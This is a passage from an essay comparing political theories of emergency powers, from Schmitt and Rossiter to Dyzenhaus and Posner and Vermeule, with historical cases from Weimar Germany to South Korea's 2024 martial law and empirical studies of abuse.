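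Locke himself repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse rulers later cite the good ones' actions as precedent. Even if the ministers used the power honestly, they would make it easier for a later, dishonest government to search 60,000 homes for some other reason.

### Schmitt on the exception

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt argued that law cannot regulate an extreme emergency. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, in George Schwab's translation, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By "exception" he meant the suspension of the entire legal order, so not every emergency decree qualified.

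Schmitt reasons that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot apply to chaos. Nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency or the measures that will end it, so a constitution can at most name who is to act. That person decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and is sovereign if nobody can check these decisions.

On this view, who is sovereign in the recipe case depends on whom people would obey. Suppose the ministers suspended the constitution and a court ordered them to restore it. The ministers would be sovereign if the police and the army went on obeying them, but if the troops obeyed only their colonel, he would be sovereign, even if no law had ever mentioned him.

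Schmitt (1926) distinguishes two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship*, a short encyclopedia article. A commissarial dictator takes office constitutionally, stays broadly within the existing constitution despite having exceptional powers, and tries to restore normal conditions. The Roman dictator is the classic example. A sovereign dictator sets aside the whole legal system to create a new one. Examples include an assembly that governs after a revolution until it has written a constitution, and a revolutionary party that claims to know what the people truly want and decides for itself when they are ready to say so freely.

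Ministers who searched the homes, released the innocent and held the election on time would be commissarial dictators. If they cancelled the election and wrote a constitution that let them search any home at any time, they would be sovereign dictators. The first week would look the same in both cases, so people could not tell from the searches alone which kind of dictatorship they lived under.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) raises two objections to Schmitt's theory of sovereignty. Legal systems have rules about who decides as well as what they may decide, so the final decision can itself rest on law. Many Western democracies also seem to have nobody who could suspend the whole law, and it is implausible that they therefore have no legal order. Schmitt's premise that nobody can predict every emergency also doesn't show that the law can't set limits in advance,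 since a state can still forbid torture in all emergencies.

A person with unchecked power to declare an exception can also decide what counts as one, and could treat a likely election defeat as a danger to the state. Schmitt supported the Nazis after they came to power in 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. Scholars still argue over whether his theory or his ambition led him to support them.

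### Rossiter's conditions

Rossiter, an American political scientist, agreed with Schmitt that no state can do without strong emergency powers. But he called them "political and social dynamite" and thought a democracy could control them. At the end of his book he sets out eleven conditions, which the table groups by what they control.

| What they control | Rossiter's conditions | What they would mean in the recipe case |
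|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a case for emergency rule | It must be necessary to save the state and its constitutional order, and it must not outlast the crisis | The ministers must show that warrants and ordinary arrests would fail |
| Who decides | Someone other than the people who will hold the powers must decide when to begin, and also when to end | The legislature votes, perhaps in a closed session |
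| Duration | The government must arrange for the powers to end before it starts to use them | The vote includes an end date |
| Extent | Every act needs a basis in law, no right may give way more than the crisis requires, and no measure may be permanent | The police may look for the method but not for drugs or unpaid taxes |
| Who governs and who answers for it | The government should represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and officials must answer later for what they did | Opposition leaders join the cabinet, and courts can hear complaints afterwards |
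| What remains | The country must return as fully as possible to its earlier condition | The police destroy the records of innocent households |

Rossiter wanted legislatures to keep meeting during long emergencies and elections to go ahead unless a crisis made them impossible. He noted that the United States held elections during both the Civil War and the Second World War. He would almost certainly expect the ministers to face the voters in seven weeks.

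The ban on publishing the method is harder to fit into Rossiter's scheme, because it is useless unless it is permanent. If the ban expired with the emergency, anyone who had kept a copy of the method could then publish it. Rossiter leaves permanent laws to the legislature, so the ministers could impose a short ban while legislators debated an ordinary statute to replace it.

Rossiter admits that some of his conditions are weak. If a government controls a disciplined majority, its own party will decide whether it gets the powers, so the vote is not much of a check. He also calls shared government little more than a "pious hope" in countries with a president. William Quirk, who introduced the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, argues more fundamentally that most of the conditions cannot be met in an open-ended emergency such as the war on terrorism, since they assume a rapid return to normal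 government.

### Agamben on the exception as a normal way of governing

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks this return to normal has largely stopped. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argues that the state of exception has become a standard technique of government, even in democracies. Executives make law by decree, temporary powers stay in force, and people grow used to both. The law then formally exists but does not protect anyone, while officials' orders have the force of law without being law. Agamben's main contemporary example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, where the United States treated them neither as prisoners of war nor as people accused of a crime.

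Agamben also thinks that Schmitt and Rossiter were wrong to model the modern exception on the Roman dictatorship, because the dictator held an office that the law had created. He compares the exception to the *iustitium*, a declared standstill of the law during which officials and even private citizens could do things that the law neither permitted nor forbade.

He explains why everyone else should distrust the ministers without setting a rule for them to follow. On his account, the forty suspects would be in the worst position, because no court has charged them and no law sets a date for their release. The next government would then find the searches less shocking and use them against a smaller threat.

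Agamben's theory does not help anyone tell a real emergency from a pretext. In February 2020, he called Italy's first measures against COVID-19 irrational and unfounded. Within about a year, the disease had killed more than 100,000 Italians. He might still have been right that some of the measures were excessive or would last too long, but someone who expects every emergency to be an excuse for control will fail to recognize a real one. Whether emergency powers usually become permanent is also a factual question, and the history of their use is better evidence on it than Roman law.

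### Gross on breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross has a similar fear but draws a practical conclusion from it. He thinks people tolerate harsh measures because they expect them to stay separate from normal life. They tell themselves that the measures will be brief, or will apply only in a distant region, in foreign affairs, or to a group they do not belong to. Gross calls this expectation the "assumption of separation" in *Misguided Response*, an essay on counterterrorism.

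In much of *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argues that the separation between emergency powers and ordinary law breaks down. In 1988, for example, the British government cited terrorism to limit the right to silence in Northern Ireland, but the new rules applied to every criminal suspect there. In 1994, Parliament adopted nearly identical rules for England and Wales. Gross reasons that if emergency powers spread like this once they are in the law, keeping them out of it may be safer.

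Gross therefore proposes leaving the law as it is. An official who believes that a disaster leaves no alternative may break it, but must admit doing so and let the public judge. McCardle (2022) explains in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* that the public could approve by re-electing the official's party, or through a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. If the public does not approve, the official may go to prison. Because officials cannot know the verdict in advance, Gross expects them to break the law only when they think the danger is worth the personal risk.

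Thomas Jefferson took a similar view of his 1803 purchase of Louisiana, for which he thought he had no constitutional authority. Quirk observes that the people could not have given the territory back, but they could have punished the president who bought it. Judge Richard Posner applied the same reasoning to torture. First Things' *State of Emergency* quotes him as writing that torture might sometimes be justified in fighting terrorism but should never be "legally justified".

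In the recipe case, the ministers would send in the police, admit that the searches were illegal, and face the voters seven weeks later. The timing would be nearly ideal, but the voters would know very little. If the police found the method, the ministers could not show it to anyone. If they found nothing, voters could not tell whether the group had fled or the analysts had been wrong. Almost all the voters would also live outside the two districts, so they would be deciding whether to forgive the government for something it had done to other people.

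McCardle adds that the victims need a final answer. He argues that a court judgment restores people's dignity by publicly recognizing that the state wronged them, and that it loses much of this value if the public can in effect overrule it. For example, a family might win damages for an illegal search, only for a popular campaign to persuade legislators to protect the officials who ordered it. He would let the executive break a statute only if judges found the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles.

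### Dyzenhaus on governing emergencies by law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the idea that officials can act for the state outside the law. He draws on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, one of Schmitt's main opponents, who held that the state is nothing more than its legal order. If so, a minister who steps outside the law has no more authority than anyone else who breaks it. Dyzenhaus objects that Gross's proposal would create a legal "black hole", a space where the state acts and no law applies.

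In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that when ordinary procedures do not suit a crisis, legislators, judges and officials can design new ones that protect secrets while still making the government justify itself. One of his examples is a British tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which can hear secret evidence against people whom the government considers a threat. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person, but generally cannot discuss that evidence with them.

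This works well for the forty suspects. A judge could hear the secret evidence against each of them within days and release anyone if the case against them was weak. The judge could not consider 60,000 homes one by one, but could ask why the police needed both districts, exclude streets with no evidence linking them to the group, and limit what the police could copy or keep.

However, a judge who has one afternoon for the hearing and hears mostly from the intelligence service may approve whatever the ministers want. Dyzenhaus calls this a "grey hole", where legal controls exist but are too weak to restrain the government. He thinks it can be worse than a "black hole", where there are no legal controls, because it makes unchecked power look lawful. Gross could fairly reply that ministers who openly break the law at least don't use a judge's approval to make their actions look legal. Still,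 even a weak hearing produces a record of what the ministers claimed, which another court can examine later, when there is less pressure.

### Posner and Vermeule on deference

The law professors Eric Posner (Richard Posner's son) and Adrian Vermeule think judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the executive has better information and can act faster and in secret. In their view, judges know much less about the threat, so they cannot reliably tell good measures from bad ones and may block some that would have saved lives.

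Posner and Vermeule treat liberty and security as two goods that both contribute to people's welfare. They argue that a competent government will already have made any change that improves one without reducing the other, so any further gain in security means less liberty. When a threat grows, extra security becomes more valuable, and a sensible government gives up some liberty to get it. They see no good reason to think that frightened officials consistently go too far, or that emergency powers only grow. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion now restrain American presidents more than law does.

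If the courts and the legislature deferred in this way, the searches could begin on the first day. The ministers would know more about the group than any judge. But they face an election in seven weeks and might gain from looking decisive, which is a reason to have someone else check their claims. Public opinion is a poor check because the public cannot see the evidence.

Jeremy Waldron had already criticized the common assumption that everyone gives up a little liberty and gets a little security in return in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He asks whose liberty is lost and whose security improves. If the country has 24 million homes, the police would search one in every 400, while every household would share the protection. Gross makes a related point about counterterrorism when discussing the legal scholar David Cole, who described the real trade as "their rights for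 our security".

Waldron also doubts that a right should shrink whenever the danger grows. If a right exists to stop the majority from sacrificing one person for its own benefit, a larger benefit to the majority is not automatically a reason to set the right aside. He also points out that giving up liberty does not guarantee security. People may support a harsh measure because it shows that the government is doing something. Citizens who lose protection against the state also become less secure in one important way, because the state can hurt them.

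Stephen Holmes, whose reply McCardle summarizes, adds that one kind of security often competes with another, and that protecting liberty can sometimes make people safer. Officers searching 60,000 homes cannot also follow up leads on the forty suspects, and residents who resent the searches may stop giving the police information.

Posner and Vermeule could include many of these effects in their calculation and give extra weight to people who bear a heavy burden. They could also say that refusing to search the homes leaves everyone in the country at risk, so the government must choose between harms. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the calculation much harder, and knowing more about the group does not make ministers better judges of how much its neighbours should have to bear.

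### Dangers that are secret, lasting or hard to recognize

These theories differ on what conditions a danger must meet before the law may be suspended. In the table, a danger counts as recognizable if people outside the executive can tell whether it exists.

| Theory | Must the public know about it? | Must it end? | Must outsiders be able to recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | No, but the Senate must | Yes | Yes, the Senate |
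| Locke | Yes, to judge what the ruler did | No | Yes, the people |
| Schmitt | No | No | No |
| Rossiter | Yes, at least afterwards | Yes | Yes, the legislature |
| Gross | Yes, soon afterwards | In practice, yes | Yes, the public |
| Dyzenhaus | No, since judges can hear secret evidence | No | Yes, judges |
| Posner and Vermeule | Not at first | Only if deference is to end | No |

The table omits Agamben because he sets no conditions for using emergency powers. Schmitt's row describes his sovereign. Unlike the sovereign, Schmitt's commissarial dictator needs an emergency that can end, because his job is to restore normal conditions.

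A severe flood meets the conditions of every theory in the table. Everyone can see the water, engineers outside the government can measure it, and it goes down. Many epidemics come close to meeting them, although it may take months or years before anyone knows when they will end.

The recipe case is harder. The danger is secret, which is a serious problem for Locke and Gross. Legislators or judges can recognize it if the ministers show them the evidence, so the Roman procedure, Rossiter's conditions and Dyzenhaus's hearings could all work. Whether the danger is temporary depends on whether the task is to catch this group or to suppress the method for good.

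These theories fit much less well with Bostrom's case for building a surveillance system before anyone has discovered the technology it guards against. Nobody can see the danger or say when it will be over, so the Senate would have no task to give a dictator and Rossiter would have no crisis to point to. Gross meant lawbreaking to be a rare response to a disaster, but his officials would have to break the law every day for years. Schmitt's sovereign could still declare an exception, and judges who followed Posner and Vermeule could still accept the executive's word that one was needed. Dyzenhaus would expect the government to seek a statute and defend it in court. Legislators would then have to justify permanent surveillance as part of normal government.

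## What governments have done with emergency powers

Political theorists' disagreements about emergency powers are partly factual. Rossiter thought end dates and watchful legislatures could keep the powers under control. Agamben thought they had become a normal way of governing, and Posner and Vermeule saw no good reason to think the powers only grow. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies, so we can compare these views with what happened.

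The table shows who declared each of nine emergencies, what it suspended, how long it lasted and who ended it. Six are famous, mostly because they went badly. The other three, in Finland, New Zealand and Canada, are included because they ended promptly.

| Emergency | Who declared it | What it suspended | How long it lasted | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | President Hindenburg, at Hitler's request | Personal liberty, free speech, assembly, private post, protection from searches | Twelve years | The Allied armies |
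| United States, 1942 | President Roosevelt | The liberty of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent | Almost three years | Roosevelt's administration |
| India, 1975 | The president, at Indira Gandhi's request | Press freedom, access to the courts, a general election | 21 months | Gandhi's government, after it lost an election |
| Egypt, 1981 | The acting president | Limits on arrest and detention, freedom to protest | More than 30 years | A military council, after an uprising |
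| Hungary, 2020 | Viktor Orbán's government | Parliament's control over decrees, by-elections | 14 weeks | The government, which declared another that autumn |
| Finland, 2020 | The government, jointly with the president | Ordinary schooling, travel to and from the capital region | Three months | The government |
| New Zealand, 2020 | The civil defence minister | Limits on closing roads and requisitioning property | Seven weeks | Nobody renewed it |
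| Canada, 2022 | Justin Trudeau's government | The right to join certain protests, protection of bank accounts | Nine days | The government |
| South Korea, 2024 | President Yoon Suk Yeol | All political activity, press freedom | Six hours | Parliament, by a vote the cabinet then obeyed |

### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public safety. He could use the army and suspend seven listed rights. He had to inform the parliament (the Reichstag) immediately and cancel any measure it rejected.

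This worked fairly well for some years. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times. In late 1923, during hyperinflation, communist risings and Hitler's failed putsch in Munich, he handed executive power to the head of the army. The republic survived, and the general gave the power back a few months later.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's budget, so President Hindenburg imposed it by decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg then used his own constitutional power to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. Many of the remaining democrats now tolerated government by decree because they feared another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

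When the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hitler was already chancellor. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended, "until further notice", all seven of the rights that the constitution let him suspend in an emergency. The police arrested thousands of Communists before the March election, and the new Reichstag then gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws on its own. The decree stayed in force until Germany's defeat.

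By 1933 Germans had lived under emergency decrees for almost three years, which fits Agamben's account. But Article 48 did not create the Depression or make people vote for the Nazis, and another constitution might have collapsed too. The case also supports Rossiter's condition that someone other than the holder of the powers should decide when they end. The constitution gave the Reichstag that right, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag for using it.

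### Interning people for their ancestry

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed an order in February 1942 that let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. The order named no ethnic group, but the army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the government held most of them in inland camps. Roughly two-thirds of those removed were American citizens.

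The internment of Japanese Americans comes close to Bostrom's frightened state, which jails people because of unreliable indicators. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, estimated in early 1942 that fewer than 3 per cent of Japanese Americans might act as saboteurs or agents, and that the authorities already knew the most dangerous ones. Even if he was right, the camps held more than thirty harmless people for each possible saboteur or agent. His estimate was probably far too high, because a commission created by Congress found in the early 1980s that there was no documented act of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

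Hawaii's experience makes it hard to believe that the camps were the reason there was no sabotage on the mainland. The islands were much closer to the fighting, and more than a third of the population had Japanese ancestry. The authorities detained only 1 or 2 per cent of Hawaii's Japanese Americans, yet there was no sabotage by Japanese Americans there either. The comparison is imperfect because the whole territory was under martial law for most of the war.

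The courts did little to check the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans while it was in force. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three, relying on the army's claims of military necessity. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because government lawyers had withheld evidence that contradicted those claims. A judge hearing secret evidence against the forty suspects in the recipe case would also have to worry that the government was withholding evidence that contradicted its claims.

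By May 1944, senior officials had recommended ending the exclusion, but Roosevelt waited until after the November election. The army announced the end one day before the Supreme Court ruled, in a second case, that the government could not keep holding a citizen it admitted was loyal. In 1988 Congress apologized and gave each survivor $20,000.

### India and Egypt

On 12 June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. Thirteen days later, on her advice, the president declared an emergency because of "internal disturbance", and her cabinet learned of it the next morning.

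The government censored the press and detained about 110,000 people, including most opposition leaders. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held, four to one, that detainees could not challenge the legality of their detention in court. Parliament twice postponed the general election by a year. Officials working to quotas also sterilized more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force. Population control was unrelated to the disturbance that Gandhi had given as her reason for declaring the emergency.

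Gandhi called an election in January 1977, and historians still argue over why. She may have expected to win. She lost her own seat, and her government revoked the emergency before leaving office. But it left in force an earlier emergency, declared more than five years before for a 1971 war with Pakistan that lasted thirteen days.

The next parliament amended the constitution to replace "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency. The whole cabinet must now give its advice in writing, and the right to life and personal liberty stays enforceable in any emergency. Later governments have still found other ways to use similar powers. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019, and used so many presidential orders that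 they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

Egypt's acting president declared an emergency in October 1981, after Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. Under the emergency, police could hold people without charge, break up small gatherings and send civilians to special courts. Hosni Mubarak, Sadat's successor, kept it in force throughout his presidency, with parliament approving each extension. The generals who took over in the 2011 uprising did not let it expire until May 2012, more than a year after his presidency ended.

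Parliament's approval was a weak check in Egypt because Mubarak's party controlled parliament. The 2014 constitution was stricter, limiting an emergency to three months with a single renewal. The government declared an emergency after bombings in 2017. Each time the limit approached, it let the emergency lapse briefly and then declared a new one. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, lists Egypt among countries that have been under almost perpetual emergency despite safeguards. It contrasts them with Mexico, which has declared only one emergency, in 1942.

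### Covid-19 in Hungary, Finland and New Zealand

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020. On 30 March parliament let Prime Minister Orbán rule by decree with no end date, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, published at the time by V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy. V-Dem also noted that people could go to prison for up to five years for reporting false or distorted claims about the disease if those claims hampered the government's response.

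Orbán gave up these powers in June, after 14 weeks, though many observers had expected him to keep them. Someone who examined only this first declaration would count Hungary as a country that gave its emergency powers back. But parliament also passed a law that made it easier to govern by decree in a future health crisis, and the government declared a new state of danger in November. In 2022 it changed the reason for the emergency from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine, and it was still renewing that emergency in 2025.

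Finland's government activated the Emergency Powers Act on 16 March 2020. Twelve days later it closed the borders of the region around Helsinki, where a large share of the cases were. It reopened them on 15 April, a few days before it had to, and ended the emergency in June. The following spring it proposed largely confining people to their homes in the worst-affected areas, but withdrew the bill when parliament's constitutional committee found it too vague.

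New Zealand's national emergency expired every seven days unless the minister extended it, which he did six times before letting it lapse. Even so, the High Court found that for the first nine days the government had ordered everyone to stay at home without proper legal authority, though the judges thought the order itself was necessary and proportionate.

Canada's emergency was brief but may never have been justified. Trudeau's government declared it in February 2022 to clear truck drivers and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks. Banks froze protesters' accounts without court orders. An official inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had not.

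The constitutions of Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all allow constitutional courts to keep reviewing the government's acts during an emergency. Gárdos-Orosz, in *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, finds that this is not enough, as the four courts' performance during the pandemic varied considerably.

### Six hours in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon declared martial law on live television. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the declaration prohibited virtually all political activity, and soldiers tried to keep legislators out of the National Assembly. Yoon wanted to stop the Assembly's opposition majority from blocking his policies.

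Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Unlike Hindenburg, Yoon had no power to dissolve the legislature. Legislators got past the soldiers and police and voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 because the decree lacked legal grounds and he had not followed the required procedure. Former ministers testified that he had told them of his decision instead of asking for their views.

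The criminal prosecutions have been unusually severe. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced former president Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The judges found that he had meant to paralyse the National Assembly (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). Yoon appealed, and in June prosecutors asked the appeals court for the death penalty, as they had at the first trial (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges*, 2026).

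Yoon's first final conviction came in July, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. In November the court upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges*, 2026). An appeals court sentenced his former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 15 years, and the judge cited Han's failure to stop Yoon (Arab News, *South Korea appeals court cuts jail term for ex-PM Han*, 2026).

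On 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea before he declared martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the finding that he intended to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. This ruling may matter most for the theory of emergency powers, because legal rules that require a real danger offer less protection if the person who wants the powers can create the danger.

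### Do emergency powers save lives in disasters?

Nine cases can show what is possible but not what is usual. In 2022 Bjørnskov and Voigt tested emergency constitutions using natural disasters, partly because governments cannot cause events such as earthquakes. Their sample included up to 1,511 country-years from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each with at least one disaster that affected more than one person in a thousand.

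They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six points. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must agree, and on what grounds. The others measure what the government gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. They then estimated, in simplified form,

ln(*killed*) = *α* + *β* ln(*affected*) + *γP* + controls + error

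Here *P* is the score for powers gained, and the controls include income, population and type of government. If emergency powers save lives, *γ* should be negative. The estimate was positive, meaning that among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the government more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result. In severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment.

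The randomness of earthquakes only partly solves the problem of establishing cause. Disasters strike well-governed and badly governed countries alike, but countries with a habit of strongman rule may write more power into their constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt control for region, legal tradition and the previous year's deaths, and find that disaster-prone countries don't have more permissive constitutions. Differences in political culture and competence, which nobody has measured, could still affect the results.

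The pattern was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. This is also hard to explain if the powers themselves cause deaths, because they should do so mainly when a government can use them. The study is good evidence against the assumption that extra powers must help, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 using V-Dem's ratings, which draw on thousands of country experts. They found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 59 per cent, so the estimate depends considerably on the details of the analysis.

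These percentages are relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 per cent. Most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The two researchers wrote in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. They give Turkey as an example. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdogan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

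Turkey also shows why it is so hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. Its democracy was already weakening before 2016, and the coup attempt might have led to a crackdown with or without a state of emergency. An emergency can cause decline, decline can lead to an emergency, or a third event such as a civil war can cause both. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for economic development, inequality and other factors, but they can't adjust for a leader's private intentions. The title of their first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse, and this comparison seems to fit their evidence.

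Rooney's thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, addresses causation more directly. It covers 147 constitutions since 1816 and examines whether strong emergency powers encourage democratic leaders to enter international conflict. Because conflict might itself lead countries to adopt strong powers, Rooney uses the specificity of each country's constitution as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The thesis finds that emergency powers do give leaders a reason to provoke conflict, which the Seoul court says Yoon tried to do. The result holds only if detailed constitutions do not affect conflict in some other way, for example by restraining leaders generally.

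Governments can also break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (about 13 per cent) as unlawful. Political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did, and autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. In a separate analysis, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that where declaring an emergency is easy, governments declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Stricter rules on declarations may therefore do little to reduce emergencies over political turmoil, the kind that governments abuse most.

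A lawful declaration can still be a terrible one, as India's Supreme Court demonstrated in 1976 when it accepted what Gandhi's government was doing.

### What the pandemic added

Covid-19 gave nearly every government the same emergency at about the same time. By early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 and scored seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive policing, and limits on the legislature and the media. Proportionate, temporary lockdowns did not count as violations.

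| Violations of democratic standards | April–June 2020 | April–June 2021 | Worst quarter for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 countries | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

The number of major violators halved within a year, but 101 of the 144 countries committed moderate or major violations at some point. Based on figures from Kolvani and colleagues, 34 of 69 democracies never went beyond minor violations, compared with 9 of 75 non-democracies.

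Some of the improvement came from courts. Lesotho's prime minister suspended parliament, and judges ruled within weeks that he had acted illegally. Malawi's courts stopped a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, the courts ruled three times against arbitrary detentions, but President Bukele ignored the rulings and later had judges removed.

In *Worth the Sacrifice?*, Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues found no relationship between governments' violations of democratic standards and Covid-19 death rates. This does not show that lockdowns were useless, since a lawful lockdown did not count as a violation. The comparison could also hide a benefit from the violations if governments became harsher where the outbreak was worse. In addition, governments that censor the press may undercount deaths.

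Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, find that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the usual pattern. Countries with a better rule of law were also at higher risk. This may be because democracies have stricter rules to break. An autocrat whose constitution permits almost anything can lock up critics lawfully. New Zealand, by contrast, broke its own law for nine days, yet Kolvani and colleagues name it among the countries that upheld democratic standards.

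International law may have helped a little to limit abuses. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) compares 139 countries week by week. Countries where democracy was at high risk were more likely to file notice that they were derogating from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Those that did were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies than at-risk countries that did not. Filing the notice may have restrained them, but it is at least as plausible that governments which cared about their reputation both filed the notice and behaved better.

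### The "stomp reflex" and its critics

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses the term "stomp reflex" for politicians' tendency to reach for more power in a crisis. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) summarizes his argument that history shows this pattern, that the pandemic was repeating it, and that citizens of democracies should be wary. He has also discussed the concern that strict emergency rules may become the norm.

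Leaders often reach for more power in a crisis, but they don't do so automatically, and governments have also reacted too little. Ninety-nine governments declared emergencies within a few months in 2020, and the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records within weeks of the September 11 attacks. But Indonesia's government was at first reluctant to declare a Covid-19 emergency because it underestimated the disease, which the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, lists as one of several reasons countries held back. Mexico has not declared an emergency of any kind in more than eighty years.

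The contrary view is that most emergency measures are proportionate and that governments withdraw them once the danger has passed. Friends of Europe's *Living in a perpetual state of emergency* describes a version popular at the end of the Cold War, that older democracies could adopt some authoritarian rule in wartime and return to normal afterwards. Youngs (2022), in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, defends the view more cautiously. He accepts that many governments abused their pandemic powers, but finds that the worst damage came where democracy was already eroding. In many democracies, courts and parliaments weakened or overturned emergency measures. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that countries postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time.

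Youngs is persuasive about the withdrawal of emergency powers, at least for the pandemic. The claim that most measures were proportionate is harder to check, because V-Dem scores countries rather than individual measures, so a country with fifty sensible rules and one brutal one counts as a violator. Kemp's thesis and Youngs's evidence are compatible, since leaders may reach for power almost everywhere but keep it mainly where nobody can take it away. In that case, the strength of a country's courts and legislature before a crisis predicts whether leaders will keep their emergency powers better than the size of the crisis does.

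### Dangers larger than any on record

None of these emergencies involved a danger on Bostrom's scale. The official worldwide death toll from Covid-19 is about 7 million. Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 170 times that number.

The evidence about rulers' motives probably applies to larger dangers too. Indira Gandhi and Yoon Suk Yeol used emergency powers against opponents when the danger was slight or invented, and a threat to civilization would give a leader like them a far better excuse. Because honest leaders would also have much stronger grounds for using these powers, people would find it harder to recognize abuse.

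The evidence on saving lives applies less well to the recipe case, because it comes mostly from disasters that everyone could see, not from secret threats. And apart from the internment, few of these governments were looking for unknown attackers before an attack. The internment is a bad precedent, but it selected people by ancestry, whereas the ministers have evidence about forty individuals.

Successful prevention is also hard to recognize afterwards. If a government stops a catastrophe, the public sees the searches and arrests but no catastrophe, and historians may judge that the government overreacted. The statistics mostly measure the harm emergency powers do. They provide much less evidence of the benefits of using them against a danger of this size, because no country has had to do so. Many people would accept a somewhat higher risk of democratic decline in return for a much lower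 risk of such a catastrophe, but they would first need to know that the measure works.

South Korea's emergency ended in six hours partly because anyone could see that there was no war. Legislators who climbed the Assembly's fences risked being shot, but they did not have to wonder whether Yoon was right. If he had said that a small group was about to publish a way to kill a billion people, and that he could not share the proof, some of them might have stayed at home.

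## Emergencies with no end and the danger of lasting tyranny

Governments have often kept emergency powers after the danger had passed. A danger created by technology may never pass, and then even an honest government would have no obvious time to give its powers back.

### Dangers with no end date

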